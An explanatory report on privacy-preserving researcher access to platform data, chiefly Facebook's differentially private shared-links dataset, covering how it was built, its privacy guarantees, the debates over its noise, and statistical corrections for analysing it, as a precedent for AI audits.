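# Privacy-preserving researcher access to social media data as a precedent for AI audits

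## Why researchers want platform data and how they can use it without receiving a copy

Privacy-preserving researcher access is any arrangement that lets outsiders analyse a company's data while the raw data stay with the company. Social media companies have tried several forms of it. Since 2020, researchers have worked with a Facebook dataset to which the company added random noise, sent their code to run inside LinkedIn and Dailymotion, and begun applying for data under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The company is the data owner. Anyone outside it who studies its data or systems is an external researcher, or an auditor if the task is to check whether a claim is true or a duty has been met.

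People concerned with audits of AI developers look to these cases because the developers also hold user data and trade secrets that they are unwilling to hand over. Another reason is that OpenMined, which built the software for the LinkedIn and Dailymotion work, argues in a UK government case study (*OpenMined*) that the work removes privacy, security and intellectual property as grounds for keeping outsiders away from AI systems. The Digital Services Act, which requires very large services to give researchers access to data, now also covers ChatGPT, which the European Commission added in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

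### What a platform records and what outsiders see

Social media apps use a recommender system, software that chooses and ranks what each user sees in the feed. The company logs what the system showed, to whom, and what that person did next. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which governs how researchers request such records, lists many examples, including each user's profile and network of contacts, the history of what the user saw and clicked, the data behind personalised recommendations, the targeting and pricing of advertisements, and the archives of moderated posts. It also lists the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to two groups of users and compares how they behave.

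An outsider with an ordinary account sees only one feed and cannot run A/B tests on other people's feeds, which seriously limits what they can learn about how a recommender system affects people. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), a project report on the OECD's AI policy site, reviewed the possible methods for studying these effects and concluded that the best are the companies' own, which outsiders cannot use.

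Outsiders used to have somewhat more access to platform data. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its application programming interface (API), the channel through which software requests data. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) points to both these losses and a new need for evidence. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for US teenagers, and somebody independent has to find out whether they work. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a UK taskforce report on data access, which found that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

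Companies' official research interfaces cover only public material, and only part of it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured the gaps by running controlled fake accounts on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts that the two apps recommended, then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces. Up to about half of the public material and up to about 83% of the accompanying metadata were missing. For one Instagram post, the app sent 236 data fields to the user's browser, and Meta's research interface supplied 100 of them.

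### Why companies refuse to hand over copies

Companies give four main reasons for refusing to share data: users' privacy, data protection law, trade secrets and security. A log of what someone read, liked and lingered over is intimate, and the pattern of activity can identify the person even after the name is deleted. Logs and ranking rules can also help a competitor. A copy on a university server gives thieves another target, and details of how a company catches abuse can help people evade detection.

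The legal argument has been the hardest to settle. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the talks behind the Facebook dataset took twenty months instead of the two they had expected. Facebook sometimes held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), together with a settlement with US regulators, barred researchers from analysing individual-level data even after the company had removed identities or aggregated the records. King and Persily thought this reading too strict, but conceded that Facebook, not they, would pay if a court disagreed with them. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that TikTok made a similar argument in October 2025, saying that loosening safeguards for researchers could bring the Digital Services Act into conflict with the GDPR.

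These reasons are open to question. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk in which the data scientist Katrin Weller observed that the platforms calling their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell data. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify a more restrictive means of access.

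The Cambridge Analytica scandal hardened the companies' stance. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality-quiz app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered information from as many as 87 million profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on US campaigns in 2016. King and Persily (2019) point out in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that the scandal began with an academic who, acting as an app developer, broke an agreement that forbade selling the data to a company.

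The story became public in March 2018. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review recalled that during the 2016 campaign they could collect the comments on a candidate's Facebook page, with the time of each comment and the commenter's screen name. They said the companies locked down their data after the scandal. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook over its handling of users' privacy, and brought separate actions against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive and Kogan.

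Kogan's contract did not control what happened to his copy of the data. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem, meaning that anyone who shares information gives up technical control over its use and can then rely only on legal or social sanctions. They propose structured transparency as an alternative, which means arranging access so that it answers a chosen question and reveals as little else as possible. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog can learn that a bag is safe without learning what is in it, and a secret ballot produces a true count without revealing anyone's vote.

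### Three routes to an answer

The data owner can release a protected dataset, as Facebook did. It counted how many people of each country, age group and gender saw, clicked or shared a given link, then added random noise to the counts. The amount of noise follows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person or action. The dataset holds more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. Approved researchers can analyse it as they like, but only with the columns Facebook chose to include. King and Persily also warned that the noise would obscure small groups and make some valid questions impossible to answer.

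In remote execution, the data owner runs the researcher's code instead of sending out the data. The researcher receives mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, and uses them to write and test a program. The owner reviews the program, runs it on the real data and returns only the approved result. Four external researchers used OpenMined's PySyft software to query LinkedIn and Dailymotion this way. Researchers can ask questions that no prepared table would answer, without seeing the underlying records.

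The last route is a secure processing environment, a controlled physical or virtual workspace where the researcher works with detailed records but cannot freely take anything away. Somebody checks the results before they leave. King and Persily reserved this kind of access for the most sensitive datasets, with continual monitoring or a full audit of the researcher's work. *Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) replied to their proposal by pointing to other models, including administrative data research facilities, which give approved researchers controlled access to records. Under the 2025 EU regulation, the national authority that handles a request can require a company to provide access through such a workspace.

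### One question through five steps

In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) used the Facebook dataset to ask what share of clicks on Facebook links goes to false news. Answering this question takes five steps on any of the routes: the data owner selects the data, protects them, admits the researcher, runs the analysis or provides the means to run it, and releases the result.

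Facebook included a link in the dataset only if at least about 100 users had shared it publicly. This inclusion threshold was meant to keep out links such as those to private photo albums and personal payment pages. In the dataset, 10% of US clicks in December 2018 went to false news. The figure was 2.5% in data from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which covered a representative panel of US desktop users and left no links out.

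Most of that gap comes from the threshold, because people share some kinds of link publicly far more than others. Of the false-news links in the Nielsen sample, 84% also appeared in the Facebook dataset, compared with 50% of links to other news and 23% of the rest. Applying those rates to about 1,000 clicks in the panel leaves about 21 of the 25 clicks on false news, 120 of the 240 on other news and 170 of the 740 on everything else. False news then accounts for 21 of 311 clicks, or 7%. The rest of the gap, from 7% to 10%, arose because Facebook had mistakenly left out roughly half of its US users. When Facebook supplied corrected data, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) also got 7% from its dataset, as they report in their addendum to the first paper.

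Data selection can also go wrong when researchers help choose the data. Applicants under the Digital Services Act have to specify the data they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on online propaganda, warns that people who have never had broad access may not know enough to do so.

Facebook also decided how to protect the data, settling on differential privacy after more than a year of discussion with King and Persily. Too little noise could expose what a person clicked, and too much would obscure the smaller numbers. Noise has little effect on the false-news question because random additions and subtractions largely cancel out in a sum over many links, and Allen and colleagues used the totals without further correction. It would distort the answer to a question about a few hundred people much more. In remote execution, the data owner sets a privacy budget, which is the total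 privacy loss allowed across all results. A small budget means noisier answers or fewer of them. A secure workspace relies more on controlling who enters and what leaves.

Whoever decides which researchers get access can exclude critics or delay everyone. Social Science One, an academic body that King and Persily founded, chose who could use the Facebook dataset, and Facebook had no part in the choice. A company that runs outsiders' code on its own servers can decide whose code to accept, unless an agreement or law prevents it. Under the Digital Services Act, national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators decide who gets access, and according to Bruns's notes, they had not approved any applications for non-public data by mid-September 2026.

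The researcher decides what to count. Allen and colleagues classed everything from 624 websites as false news because researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified those sites as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news. Their measure therefore includes accurate stories from those sites and excludes invented stories in respectable newspapers. With remote execution, a program written on mock data may run without errors on the real data and still miscount, for example because the real records contain a code for missing values that the mock data lack. The researcher must also trust the data owner to have run the program on the right table. Inside a workspace, the researcher can look at the records and notice something odd, provided the tools are adequate. Under the 2025 regulation, companies must not restrict which analytical tools researchers use.

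The company's interest in the answer matters most when results are released. King and Persily describe a standoff that predates all three routes, in which employees and consultants see everything but need permission to publish, while outside academics may publish freely but lack the data. Facebook agreed to give up approval of findings from its dataset. Where results have to pass an output check, the checker can mistakenly release a table in which one cell describes one identifiable person, or withhold an embarrassing percentage in the name of privacy. The second worry has some basis, since Bekavac and Mayer note that certain platforms require researchers to submit drafts before publication even when the data are public.

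### Confidentiality, accuracy and assurance

An arrangement for access can do well on one of three properties and badly on another, so it helps to judge them separately.

Confidentiality means that nobody learns more about the users, or about the company's secrets, than the chosen result reveals. Trask and colleagues divide it into input privacy, which keeps the data hidden from whoever processes them, and output privacy, which prevents the recipient of a result from inferring the input data from it.

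A released figure is accurate if it is close to what the same calculation would give on the company's full, unaltered records. Noise and the inclusion threshold both reduce accuracy, but Facebook had disclosed both, so Allen and colleagues could try to estimate how much accuracy was lost.

Assurance means that an outsider has good grounds to believe the data came from the company's working systems and that nobody dropped or replaced any part of them, by accident or on purpose. Assurance failed when half of Facebook's US users were missing from the data. The noise protected users' privacy as intended, but researchers were unknowingly studying the wrong population.

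Assurance is hard to combine with confidentiality because the details that would let an outsider check a result are often the ones the data owner wants to hide. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a driving licence. A doorman needs only the customer's date of birth, but would not accept that line cut out of the licence, because nothing would show that it was genuine or belonged to the customer.

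## How Facebook's protected dataset of shared links was built

The plan for the dataset dates from the weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, has recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called within days to ask for a study of the company's effect on the election. King wanted all the data the study needed and the freedom to publish without Facebook's approval, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to grant both. King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, therefore designed Social Science One to give the necessary data to one group of people and the freedom to publish to another.

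Under the design, a commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements and see everything relevant inside the company, but give up the right to publish research based on what they saw. Other academics would propose projects, and the commission would choose among them. Facebook would supply data to the selected teams, who could publish their findings. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission was supposed to say so publicly. Foundations would pay for the research. Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, lists the Democracy Fund, the Hewlett and Knight foundations, the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network among them.

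Facebook kept some influence. It appointed the first chairs jointly with the foundations. According to the company's own announcement of the full dataset, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* (Nayak, 2020), it also kept a limited check on papers before publication, to catch confidential or user data included by mistake.

### Delays and releases

The dataset as first planned contained exact counts, with no noise added. According to an account from MPI-SWS, a Max Planck institute for software research in Germany, Facebook removed individual identifiers and grouped events into seven-day periods, ages into five-year bands and locations into states or regions of similar size. King and Persily thought that this grouping, together with vetting the researchers and monitoring their analyses, would protect users well enough, but Facebook disagreed.

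In January 2019 Social Science One announced that Facebook needed more time to ensure the project was legal. By the end of April it had approved more than sixty researchers, but they still had no links dataset to study. In the meantime, Social Science One offered them quicker access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's ad library. In August, according to Poynter, BuzzFeed News reported that the funders had given Facebook until 30 September to provide the dataset, or the project would end.

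Facebook delivered a first version of the dataset in mid-September. It covered about 32 million links and held 544 million values, or seventeen for each link. According to Social Science One, these values described how many times users had shared the link publicly, how often they did so without clicking on it, how many had flagged it as false news, spam or hate speech, whether fact-checkers had reviewed it, and which country had shared it most. The data did not show how many people had seen a link, or anything about their age or politics.

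The full version added both. According to *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020), Messing's team at Facebook launched it on 17 January 2020, and the public announcements followed in February. Facebook had condensed about a billion gigabytes of raw records into the dataset's 38 million links and 10 trillion values. By then, Nayak wrote, Facebook had put more than $11 million and over 20 full-time staff into the work, and 60 researchers at 30 universities had access.

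The dataset kept growing, and an update in August 2020 extended it to 46 countries. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) gives a count of over 40 trillion values, and *Cracking the Privacy Code* (Robinson, 2023) gives a count of 63.5 million links.

### From raw logs to tables

Facebook began by cleaning the links. The same article can have many web addresses, for instance because a website adds a tracking code to each copy. An address can also contain private information, such as an email address. Facebook's software merged addresses that led to the same page and removed material that looked sensitive. It also rounded the time at which somebody first posted a link down to the nearest ten minutes, according to Meta's *Private environment data tables*.

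Next, Facebook counted each combination of user, link and action once. Somebody who liked five posts containing the same link added one like to the total, in the month of the first like. This makes the privacy calculation simple, because one action can change only one count, and only by 1. It also hides accounts that post the same link hundreds of times, which are important to people who study organised propaganda.

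Facebook then added a random number to each link's count of public sharers before comparing it with the inclusion threshold of 100. With a sharp cut-off, anyone who knew that exactly 99 other people had shared a link publicly could have learned whether a particular person was the hundredth by checking whether the link appeared. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) gives the distribution of the random numbers as Laplace noise, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 5. A link with 95 public sharers therefore has about an 18% chance of being included, and one with 80 has less than a 1% chance. Once included, a link stays in the dataset, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024). Facebook treated the links' addresses as public knowledge and did not disguise them. The threshold also skews the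 mix of links, as the false-news example showed.

One table in the dataset describes each link, with its title, summary, fact-checkers' rating and the number of users who reported it. A much larger table counts eleven actions: viewing, clicking, sharing, sharing without clicking, commenting, liking, and reacting with love, laughter, surprise, sadness or anger. Each row covers one combination of link, country, month, age bracket and gender. For the United States, Facebook also split users into five political groups, from most liberal to most conservative, plus a group it could not place. It estimated users' leanings from the Pages they had connected with, by comparing those Pages' audiences with the audiences of politicians' Pages.

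Three genders, seven age brackets (one of them for users who gave no age) and 31 months make 651 rows for each link in each country, and the six political groups raise the US figure to 3,906. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* puts the original total at about 635 billion rows, or roughly 16,700 per link. Most rows had true counts of zero, but Facebook had to keep them because leaving one out would reveal that its counts were zero.

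Facebook then added noise to each count. The noise was a separate random number for each one, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Some of the results look absurd, because a link can have a negative number of views, or more shares without clicks than total shares.

Finally, Facebook limited access to approved researchers, who connect to its research tool, write queries in an online notebook and run them on the servers that hold the tables. According to Meta's documentation, they can download a smaller set of tables but not the full set. Their contract forbids them to share the data with anyone else. A journal that wants to verify a finding has to apply for access itself. Fraxanet and colleagues worried that they might be unable to repeat their own analysis if Meta withdrew access or changed the data.

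### What the noise guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Take two versions of the raw data, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one action, say one person's like of one link. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise and publishes the outcome. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

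Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, and the published table is almost as likely without the like as with it. Seeing the table therefore tells an observer very little about whether the like happened, even one who already knows every other action in the data.

Gaussian noise does not quite meet this definition, because the ratio of the two probabilities exceeds any fixed limit far out in the tails of the bell curve. The usual remedy is to add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side, which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The figures below all use a δ of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

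Facebook kept its accounts in a related form, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits Gaussian noise better. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The measure has an adjustable order, α, and a higher order gives more weight to the outcomes that best tell the two distributions apart. A procedure satisfies the definition with parameter ρ if, for every α greater than 1,

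D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

Suppose a single action changes a count by 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The divergence between the two bell curves is then exactly α/(2σ²), so

ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Two properties make ρ convenient. The values for separate releases simply add up, which is how one keeps track of a privacy budget. And a procedure with parameter ρ also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

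ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The privacy guarantee also covers anything researchers calculate from the noisy tables, so querying those tables uses no more of the privacy budget. New figures calculated from the raw records do use more of it, so Meta told researchers that it could not supply all the exact quartiles and other summaries they had asked for.

### One like and a thousand likes

The sample code in *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, Meta's guide to analysing the dataset, uses a standard deviation of 22 for the noise on likes. With that much noise, a row with a true count of 40 likes will usually show a figure between −4 and 84, and a row with a true count of 3,000 will usually show one between 2,956 and 3,044.

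For one like, ρ is 1/(2 × 22²), or about 0.001, which converts to an ε of about 0.22. Since e^0.22 is about 1.25, one like can make a given outcome at most about 25% more probable, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. Someone accused of liking a particular link can therefore deny it, because the dataset provides almost no evidence that they did.

A person who liked 1,000 different links is included in 1,000 different counts, each with its own noise. The privacy losses add up to a ρ of about 1.03 and an ε of about 7.9. The limit on the ratio is then about 2,700, which rules out very little.

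The protection weakens because an attacker can combine the counts. Suppose an attacker has a list of the 1,000 links and somehow knows everyone else's likes. In any one count, the person's like adds 1, against noise of 22. If the attacker adds up all 1,000 counts, the person contributes 1,000, but the noise grows only with the square root of the number of counts, to about 700. The person's contribution is now nearly one and a half standard deviations of the noise. The attacker would not be certain, but would have real evidence that this person's history is in the data.

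Under action-level privacy, the datasets D and D′ differ by one action, while under user-level privacy they differ by everything one person did, so the user-level guarantee covers that person's whole record. Meta promises action-level privacy and says that it also brings "a degree of user-level differential privacy."

How large a degree depends on how active the user is. For each type of action, Facebook estimated a number k such that 99% of users had taken that action on no more than k different links. It then set the noise so that a user at that limit would have a ρ of 0.0052. Rearranging the formula gives

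σ = √(k / (2 × 0.0052)).

For likes, a k of 5 gives the σ of 22 in Meta's sample code. The political data scientist Simon Hegelich, citing the dataset's codebook, reports a k of 1 and a σ of 10 for most of the other actions. Views need far more noise, because people scroll past many more links than they react to.

In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the privacy blogger Ted converts these settings into the more familiar ε. For any one type of action, 99% of users have an ε of at most 0.41. Across all types, 96.6% of users have a ρ of at most 0.0728 and an ε of at most 1.69. Ted's conversions are tighter than the formula above, which would give ε values of 0.49 and 1.90. The total ρ is fourteen times the allowance for one type, which matches the eleven actions in the large table plus the three kinds of user report.

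Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020) note in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* that the 3.4% of users outside that guarantee are the most active, and that the dataset describes links that billions of people saw. The weaker protection therefore applies to tens of millions of people. The person with 1,000 likes has used about 200 times the normal allowance on likes alone. Ted adds that the published budget leaves out the inclusion threshold and the estimation of k, which also draw on the raw data.

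Facebook could have protected heavy users as well as everyone else by adding more noise, or by capping each person's contribution and discarding the excess. The noise needed grows with the largest contribution one person can make, as Ted explains elsewhere. Without a cap, Facebook would have had to raise σ for likes from 22 to about 310 to bring the person with 1,000 likes down to a ρ of 0.0052. A cap would have kept the noise down but discarded much of the data on the most active users.

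### Whether the noise was needed

Hegelich, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, led the project's only team at a German university. When the full dataset came out, he publicly called the initiative a failure and the dataset useless. He mainly argues that the noise protects users from a threat that does not exist. The tables contain counts of people in broad groups. If an exact table showed that 3,000 American women aged 25 to 34 had liked a link mocking Donald Trump, nobody could identify any of them from that figure. Even if the count were 1, Hegelich argues, it could have been any of Facebook's millions of American users, so the woman could plausibly deny having liked the link without any noise in the data.

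The noise seemed even stranger because anyone with access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool, could search for a link, open a public post containing it and read the names of the users who had reacted. Hegelich concluded that if the GDPR required noise on anonymous counts, Facebook would have had to shut down CrowdTangle immediately. Private companies also kept access to Facebook data through its programming interface after most researchers had lost it. One of them was Crimson Hexagon, an analytics firm that King had co-founded. Hegelich saw this as a conflict of interest, though he did not allege that it had affected King's work.

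Hegelich also thought that the restrictions were suspiciously good at blocking research that was awkward for Facebook. Disinformation campaigns may involve only a few hundred links, and noise does most damage to small sets. Facebook counted each user once, although hyperactive accounts drive some of these campaigns. The data start in January 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and the US election that had prompted the project. He also asked why Facebook needed a threshold and a locked research tool if the noise gave the mathematical guarantee it claimed. He believed that Facebook wanted to look cooperative while controlling what researchers could find, and that privacy gave it a respectable reason to withhold data. He added that Social Science One had asked the teams not to release their results or speak to the media until a joint journal publication was ready.

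Parts of this go too far, because exact counts can expose people when an observer already knows something about them. For example, exactly one American aged 65 or over, with a gender other than male or female on their profile, might have shared a certain link, in a public post. A neighbour who saw the post could look for the row with a single share. From that row, the neighbour could learn Facebook's private estimate of the person's politics and whether they had clicked on the article before sharing it. The amount of noise Facebook used completely hides a count of 1.

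The comparison with CrowdTangle also gives Hegelich a strong case against noise for likes and other public reactions, but a much weaker one for views and clicks. People who react to a public post know that others can see their reaction. They don't expect strangers to see which links they clicked on or scrolled past, and CrowdTangle never showed that. King and Persily stressed that no internet company had given researchers data on exposure to links before.

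Some of the other restrictions still add protection. The threshold was meant to keep out links such as the address of a private photo album, which noise on the counts does not hide. Controlled access gives some extra protection to the heavy users whom action-level privacy covers poorly. It is harder to see why Facebook had to restrict access to the tables to protect users in general, and Hegelich reasonably asked the company to publish them if it believed in its own privacy guarantee.

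Hegelich is partly right about the damage to research. He sampled the tables and found that the average count was close to zero in every column except views, where it was 6.6. With noise of 10 or more, a researcher can learn almost nothing from most individual cells. But he exaggerated when he imagined noise turning 3,000 likes into 136, a change of more than a hundred standard deviations. Larger totals are still accurate enough to be useful. In *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2023) used the noisy counts to score the politics of websites' audiences, and their scores correlated at above 0.87 with earlier measures. Buntain nevertheless told Robinson that noise might swamp the signal in the vast majority of the dataset, and that Facebook should revisit its protections.

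Like Hegelich, King and Persily had thought the noise unnecessary, and they described differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem". But they disagreed with Hegelich about Facebook's motive, which they attributed to the legal risk it ran. They cited guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, to support their more permissive reading of the GDPR, but did not persuade Facebook. Differential privacy offered a way out of the deadlock because regulators seemed to accept it and the US Census Bureau was already using it.

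They proposed a legal safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from punishment for sharing data with researchers under set conditions. They asked the European Commission and the FTC to create one, and even to make sharing compulsory. A safe harbour would also help to settle the argument about motives. As long as sharing carries a legal risk, cautious and obstructive companies can both cite that risk when they refuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. If the risk were removed, a company that still refused would need another reason.

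The evidence does not show that Facebook acted in bad faith. The company spent heavily on the project and brought in outside specialists in differential privacy to check the method, although a firm that wanted good publicity might have done the same. It seems clear that legal acceptability determined the form of protection. In their account of the negotiations, King and Persily mention no test of how easily someone could have identified users in the original, noise-free tables.

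### Access today

Researchers could still apply for the dataset in September 2025, when Fraxanet and colleagues revised their paper and directed readers to Social Science One's application page. Meta's undated documentation also points new researchers to an application, and Meta describes updates every January and July. Neither source confirms that Meta is still admitting new teams in late 2026.

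## What can and cannot be learned from data with added noise

Researchers who use Facebook's tables know how much noise the company added to each type of count, but not the noise in any particular cell. How much this matters depends mainly on how many cells they can combine to answer their question.

The noise added to each count of likes has a standard deviation of 22, so a cell with 5 true likes will usually show a figure between −39 and 49, which is useless. But if a researcher adds up 10,000 cells that average 5 likes each, the true total is 50,000. Because the noise in each cell is independent, the variances add up, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 22 × √10,000, or 2,200. The researcher's total will therefore usually be within 9% of the true one.

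Adding cells helps only if they contain real activity. If a link has 2,000 American likes, adding up all 3,906 of its US rows, most of them empty, gives a total with noise of about 1,375, more than two-thirds of the true count. Fraxanet and colleagues found that about 70% of the engagement with a news link comes in its first two months. Adding up only the 252 rows for those months would capture about 1,400 likes with noise of only 350. Meta advises researchers to leave out the later months for this reason.

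### Why the noise biases a regression

Because the noise averages to zero, a large enough sample makes it harmless in totals, but not in regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a link gets for each extra like. Let x be the true number of likes and y the number of shares, with y = βx + e, where β is the true slope and e is everything else that affects shares. The researcher sees only x + v, where v is noise with variance σ². Ordinary regression calculates the slope by dividing the covariance of recorded likes and shares by the variance of recorded likes. The noise is unrelated to shares, so the covariance is still β × Var(x). But the variance has grown to Var(x) + σ². In a large sample, the estimated slope is therefore

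β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + σ²).

If the true like counts have a variance of 900, noise with a standard deviation of 22 adds 22², or 484, for a total of 1,384. A true slope of 1.0 then shrinks to 900/1,384, or 0.65. This shrinkage, called attenuation, happens because the noise spreads the points out horizontally and flattens the line fitted through them. Rows with very high recorded counts tend to have positive noise, and rows with very low recorded counts tend to have negative noise, so their true counts tend to be less extreme than the recorded ones.

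Even with a billion rows, the estimate would still be wrong at 0.65, though more precise. Noise in the share counts, by contrast, would make the estimated slope less certain without biasing it.

With several noisy predictors, the bias can go in any direction. According to Social Science One's *Analyzing Data From Facebook*, ignoring the noise can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its sign. Suppose that shares rise by 1 with each like and fall by 0.2 with each comment, and that likes and comments each have a true variance of 900 and a correlation of 0.8. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for comments, ordinary regression gives slopes of 0.42 for likes and +0.23 for comments, so comments seem to increase sharing. This happens because the recorded like count is a poor guide to the true one, and comments tend to be high where likes are high, so comments pick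 up part of the effect of likes.

### The correction and its price

Evans and King showed how to remove this bias. The usual formula for the slopes is

b = (X′X/n)⁻¹ (X′y/n),

where X is the table of recorded predictors, y is the outcome and n is the number of rows. If every variable is measured from its own average, X′X/n contains the predictors' variances and covariances. Independent noise inflates the variances but leaves the covariances alone, on average. Evans and King therefore subtract the known noise variances before calculating the slopes:

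β̃ = (X′X/n − S²)⁻¹ (X′y/n).

S² is a table with the noise variance of each predictor on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the example with likes and comments, the recorded variances are 1,384 and 1,000. Subtracting the noise variances, 484 and 100, gives 900 for both, and the slopes return to 1 and −0.2. The method works because Facebook published the noise levels. Researchers whose measurements are inaccurate for other reasons usually have to estimate the size of the error.

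The corrected slope has a larger standard error, meaning it is less certain. In the regression with likes alone, if shares scatter around the true line with a variance of 900, the standard error of the corrected slope is about 1.6 times what it would be with exact like counts. The researcher would need about 2.7 times as many rows to get the same precision.

Correcting for the noise becomes much less precise when the true counts vary little, as they do in the many nearly empty rows. If their true variance is 10, the recorded variance will be about 494. In a sample of 10,000 rows, that figure is typically off by about 7 in either direction, so subtracting the noise variance of 484 might leave 3 or 17. The corrected slope could easily be three times too large or little more than half its true size. With a million rows, the typical error in the recorded variance is only about 0.7, and the correction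 becomes useful again. A larger sample therefore makes the corrected estimate more precise, but it does not reduce the bias in an uncorrected one.

Evans and King released PrivacyUnbiased, free software for the R programming language that makes the correction. Its documentation, *georgieevans/PrivacyUnbiased* (2021), describes two ways to calculate the uncertainty, by simulation or by repeatedly resampling the data. Facebook adapted the software for Python as svinfer, which can run on tables too large for a computer's memory. To use it, the researcher lists each predictor and its noise variance.

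The Python version is more limited. According to Meta, it handles linear regression and logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. It does not support squared terms, logarithms, ratios of two predictors, interactions (where the effect of one predictor depends on another), categorical variables or missing data. PrivacyUnbiased can handle squared terms and interactions.

### Ratios need a large denominator

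Many questions about social media concern proportions, such as the share of a link's likes that came from conservatives. Suppose a link has 20 likes from conservatives and 20 from liberals. Typical noise could change these counts to 42 and −2, and the calculated conservative share would then be 105%. If the noise brought the total close to zero, the percentage could be almost anything.

In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II*, Evans and King (2020) extended their correction to regressions that use proportions and weighted averages. They tested it on simulated data with 100,000 rows, where each proportion came from two counts averaging 10 and 50. Ordinary regression became more biased as they added noise. The corrected estimates stayed approximately unbiased, even when the noise in the smaller count was as large as that count's natural variation.

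This test had proportionally much less noise than Facebook's data. The noise in the simulation had a standard deviation of about 3 or 4, against a total of about 60. In the Facebook tables, the noise is usually larger than the count. Researchers who want a proportion should therefore add up many cells before dividing.

Buntain and colleagues used data with added noise to measure the politics of the audiences for websites and individual links. They scored each link or website by averaging the political groups of the people who engaged with it, from −2 for the most liberal to +2 for the most conservative. Buntain explained to Robinson that the team ran simulations to find how much engagement a link needs before the signal overwhelms the noise. They then built a model that gives the minimum engagement needed for any of the dataset's noise settings.

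According to Fraxanet and colleagues, the team arrived at a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 for reliable scores. A link's American likes in one month, across the five political groups, fill 105 cells, and their total has noise with a standard deviation of about 225. If the ratio is the total divided by that standard deviation, the link would need about 3,600 likes in that month, which helps to explain Buntain's view that noise might swamp most of the data.

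The correlations above 0.87 with earlier measures are good evidence that the method works for popular sites, but they do not validate scores for individual links, which have much less data. Scores based on views or likes did not differ significantly from those based on shares, which is useful because researchers studying other platforms can often see only shares. However, the people who viewed links from these sites seemed more moderate than those who shared or liked them.

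The scores for individual links also showed patterns that website averages do not. The New York Times has a left-leaning audience overall, but some of its articles were popular on the right. Most YouTube videos shared on Facebook attracted users from across the political spectrum, which Buntain took as evidence against YouTube's reputation as a bastion of far-right content.

### Four years of news on Facebook

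Fraxanet and colleagues used the dataset to follow American news reading from January 2017 to December 2020. They started with the 2,629 most-viewed websites, the top 1%, which accounted for more than 77% of views. Of these, 1,231 had both a political score and a quality score from earlier research. The team treated them as news sites and analysed about 6.3 million of their links.

One measure of segregation was the monthly difference between the average political score of the sites conservatives clicked on and that of the sites liberals clicked on. The share of clicks that went to low-quality sites was mostly between 20% and 30%.

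The researchers found that engagement with news started to rise in early 2018 and fell abruptly in early 2020. Around both dates, the gap between conservatives and liberals widened and the quality of the news they read declined. The change was larger in 2020, when conservatives moved towards more extreme sites.

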